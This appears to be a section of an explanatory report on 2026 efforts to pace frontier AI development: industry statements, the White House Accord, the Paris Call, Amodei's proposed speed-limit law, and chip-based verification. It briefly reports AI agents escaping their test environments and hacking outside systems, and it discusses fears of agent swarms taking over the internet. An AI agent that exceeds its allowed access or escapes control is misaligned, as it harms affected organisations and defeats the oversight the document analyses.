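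### Can specialised AI do the work?

AlphaFold is a specialised system that predicts the shapes of molecules and does little else. It can't write its own successor, so nobody worries much about losing control of it. Specialised systems have produced many of the useful results so far, including better weather forecasts and tools that find methane leaks. But they can still help people do harm. The software that disguised toxins from DNA screening, for example, was specialised.

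One objection to relying on narrow tools is that general models now do much of the work in science. Anthropic's Claude has designed proteins that stick to disease targets, and Mythos found flaws that human experts had missed for years. A general model can also read the literature, choose a question, write the code, run a specialised program like AlphaFold and decide what to try next, which no collection of narrow tools can do alone.

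Relying only on narrow tools would therefore be a mistake, but that is a reason to use general models, not necessarily to hurry to build stronger ones. Existing models would remain available during a slowdown, and people still have a lot to learn about using them. On biology problems, for example, AI working alone often did better than novices working with its help.

In 2025 the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a compromise between narrow tools and general agents, a "Scientist AI" with broad knowledge but no goals of its own. It would explain evidence and estimate probabilities, and people would decide what to do. Such a system might suggest a vaccine without being able to order the ingredients. It might be less profitable, since customers will pay more for an agent that does the whole task. A company that sold only this kind of system could lose business to its rivals,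 so safer designs don't by themselves remove the pressure to race.

### Attempts to slow down in 2026

The 2026 calls for a slowdown came after AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached beyond their test environments, in some cases breaking into other organisations' systems. Anthropic had already asked in June for a globally coordinated way to pause.

In a statement published on July 28, "Pacing the Frontier", employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case this ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures by August 2, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI agreed that the world may at some point need to pace AI, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee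 Open Letter*.

The employees' statement bound nobody, so there was no compliance to verify, but it may still have helped. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can keep racing simply because each expects the other to. A public statement by senior staff at several rivals is some evidence that this expectation is wrong.

On September 12, Amodei called for a slowdown straight away. He thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet if it was more capable and no better aligned. His plan had three steps:

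1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like that of employees. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify them.

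Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. *Hey Dario* (2026), a Washington Free Beacon editorial critical of Amodei, noted that his counterparts at OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had joined the call. Their support didn't bind them to a slower pace or bring in any Chinese laboratory.

Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Competition law normally forbids rivals to agree to produce less, because customers then get less for their money. An agreement to delay new models for safety can look much the same. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

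A law would largely avoid this problem. Companies that obey the same legal limit aren't conspiring, and American courts generally protect companies that jointly lobby for a law. The suit is a reason to prefer legislation over a private deal, though it could also discourage companies from discussing safety in the meantime.

President Xi visited Washington in the last week of September. He and President Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) describes the summit as producing few breakthroughs, but both governments confirmed the channel.

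This agreement covers only two governments and doesn't limit what their companies can build. It gives neither side a way to check whether the other is reporting everything. But the channel could be very useful in a crisis. If an American company's agents escaped and attacked a Chinese power grid, Beijing might think Washington had ordered it, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. About a week after the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026).

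### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should have:

- Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, both in training and in use.
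- An internal team to check that those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them too.
- An independent committee of the company's board to receive all these reports and make sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. No Chinese developer signed it. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of penalties in the Accord, and companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

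This is a serious weakness. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later failed. Internal controls can also fail. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent board committee might have heard those warnings, so the Accord could improve safety if companies take it seriously. But it sets no limit on speed, and Gan finds that audits alone don't slow a race.

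Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". David Sacks, now an adviser to Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the Accord into law later.

### Paris and the November plan

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A company could keep this promise without slowing down. Since it can decide for itself when testing is appropriate, outsiders would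 also struggle to show that it had broken the promise.

Amodei published a more demanding plan on November 30. He proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies to check compliance, limits on how quickly AI can build its own successors, and broader powers to control the pace of frontier development. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the government could block risky training. The law would bind every frontier developer in the United States but not developers in China.

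Five such waits before AI surpassed human scientists in every field would add 10 to 15 months. In Gan's main case, a rule that adds 12 months lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. The comparison is rough, because a company could continue some of its research while it waited, but it suggests that the speed limit could reduce the danger substantially and still leave most of it in place.

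The plan has no force unless Congress passes it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. But Democrats will take control of both houses in January, and their leaders have supported calls for an AI bill, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Trump could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

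### What would make an agreement work?

An agreement has to bind all the leading developers, since each will otherwise worry about those left out. One solution is for it to take effect only when everyone on a list has joined, so that nobody is bound before the others. But this gives everyone on the list a veto. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests needs 44 particular countries to ratify it, and it has never come into force.

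Developers also need a way to check that their rivals are complying. Large computing sites are a good place to start. A site with 100,000 advanced chips uses roughly 150 megawatts, about as much as a small city, and needs large buildings and cooling equipment that satellites can see. Most advanced AI chips also come from very few factories, so new ones are easier to track.

Finding a site doesn't tell inspectors what its chips are doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this:

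1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of part of the model it is training.
2. The developer keeps records of its training runs.
3. Inspectors take a random sample of chips and compare their snapshots with the records, rerunning pieces of the training where necessary.
4. Governments track chip sales, so that a developer can't simply hide the chips it uses for forbidden work.

The sample can be small, however large the site is. If a developer secretly uses 1% of its chips for a forbidden run, a random check of 300 chips has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But this works only for chips the inspectors know about, and only if the developer can't tamper with the snapshots.

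Amodei's speed limit is harder to check from outside. A data centre where AI agents are designing their successor may look the same as one where they are serving customers. Evaluators inside the company could read the research plans and the agents' records. Checks between countries would require letting foreign inspectors into the most secret laboratories, or finding ways to answer their questions without revealing the research.

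Buterin's emergency measure would avoid some of this. Large AI chips would need new permission every week from several international bodies, and the permission would cover every chip or none. Governments could then cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, and no country could keep its own chips running while switching off a rival's. But a very large number of chips would first need secure hardware, and a country that feared losing access in a war would be reluctant to agree.

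### When dangerous models need fewer chips

Better methods let developers train an equally capable model with fewer chips, so a limit that is safe today may not be safe in three years. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. Amodei's account of this summer suggests the pace may now be faster.

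The table shows how long it would take until somebody could train a dangerous model at a hidden site, assuming that the model takes 100,000 chips to train today, that inspectors can reliably find any site with more than 1,000, and that the chips themselves don't improve.

| Computing power needed halves every | Time until 1,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|
| 8 months | 4 years 5 months |
| 4 months | 2 years 3 months |
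| 2 months | 1 year 1 month |

An agreement could lower its threshold every year, but inspectors would have to watch more and more sites, including many owned by universities and ordinary businesses. The agreement could also restrict research into more efficient methods, but this would be very hard to enforce because ideas are easy to hide. Slowing the leading laboratories should slow this research somewhat, since they need computing power to test ideas and increasingly use AI to find them.

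A limit on computing power is therefore better at delaying a technology for a few years than at preventing it permanently. The delay would be most useful if governments used it for alignment research, stockpiles and secure software. If they did little, the agreement could end with more people able to build the dangerous model and no better protection against it.

### Objections to pacing

Some critics think the leading companies want rules that keep competitors out. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford auditors and legal teams more easily than small ones, and a speed limit could protect whoever is ahead when it starts. Developers of open models have particular reason to worry, because they can't withdraw a model after releasing it. Willison notes that Anthropic didn't sign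 a July letter supporting open-source AI. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on models with open weights, but it wants a crackdown on large-scale copying of its models' outputs.

Karpf also distrusts Amodei's motives but reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Sacks. He thinks an unregulated race for customers and investors is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, and that the industry shouldn't be trusted to police itself. If he is right, Congress should respond to the risk of regulatory capture by writing stronger rules with less help from Anthropic. Legislators could reduce that risk by applying the rules only to developers with very large computing budgets, and by having a public body choose the evaluators.

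Another objection is that the United States would lose its lead. An American law would slow only American laboratories, and the agreement between Trump and Xi does not slow Chinese ones. Amodei proposes coordinating at home while keeping export controls, so that the American advantage in computing power gives laboratories time to be cautious. This could work for a while, but the export controls may make China less willing to take part in his third step.

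People could also die because of a delay, which is why Bostrom thinks those alive today may have reason to hurry. Amodei feels this personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

About 15 million people die every 90 days, less than 0.2% of the world's population. One 90-day wait for superintelligence could lose at most that many lives, and only if superintelligence would have saved everyone from the day it arrived. By a simple count of lives, the wait is worth it if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.2 percentage points. The actual death toll from waiting would be smaller, because new medicines need trials and factories. But the toll grows with each wait, and a delay in which researchers learned nothing would lose lives for no benefit.

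### Could shared projects make rivals less hostile?

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams take fewer risks when they care less about losing. Working together against a pandemic or a nuclear accident might therefore make AI safer too, if it built trust. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that solving today's global problems would also give governments practice for the harder agreements that superintelligence may require.

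The eradication of smallpox gives some reason for hope. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign against the disease in 1958 and donated enormous amounts of vaccine. The United States provided money and experts, and smallpox was gone by 1980. Yet in the same period, the Soviet Union secretly produced smallpox as a weapon. The two countries could cooperate against a disease without trusting each other, but their cooperation didn't stop the weapons programme.

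Even cheap projects can fail. In 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to open a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share warnings of missile launches. The centre could have helped prevent the kind of false alarm both sides feared, but it never opened.

Distrust is also only part of the problem. In Gan's model, the commercial prize makes laboratories hostile even if they don't distrust each other. A joint project on vaccines would not change that prize, but an agreement to share the benefits of AI would reduce it. In the earlier two-team race, the leader has an advantage of 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If sharing halved enmity to 0.25, the leader could raise its safety level to 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall to 20%.

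A winner with a decisive advantage could break its promise to share the benefits. Rivals would have more reason to trust an agreement that took effect before anyone had won. For instance, companies could buy large stakes in each other, if competition law allowed it, and governments could start by sharing the vaccines and medicines that AI has already helped to design.
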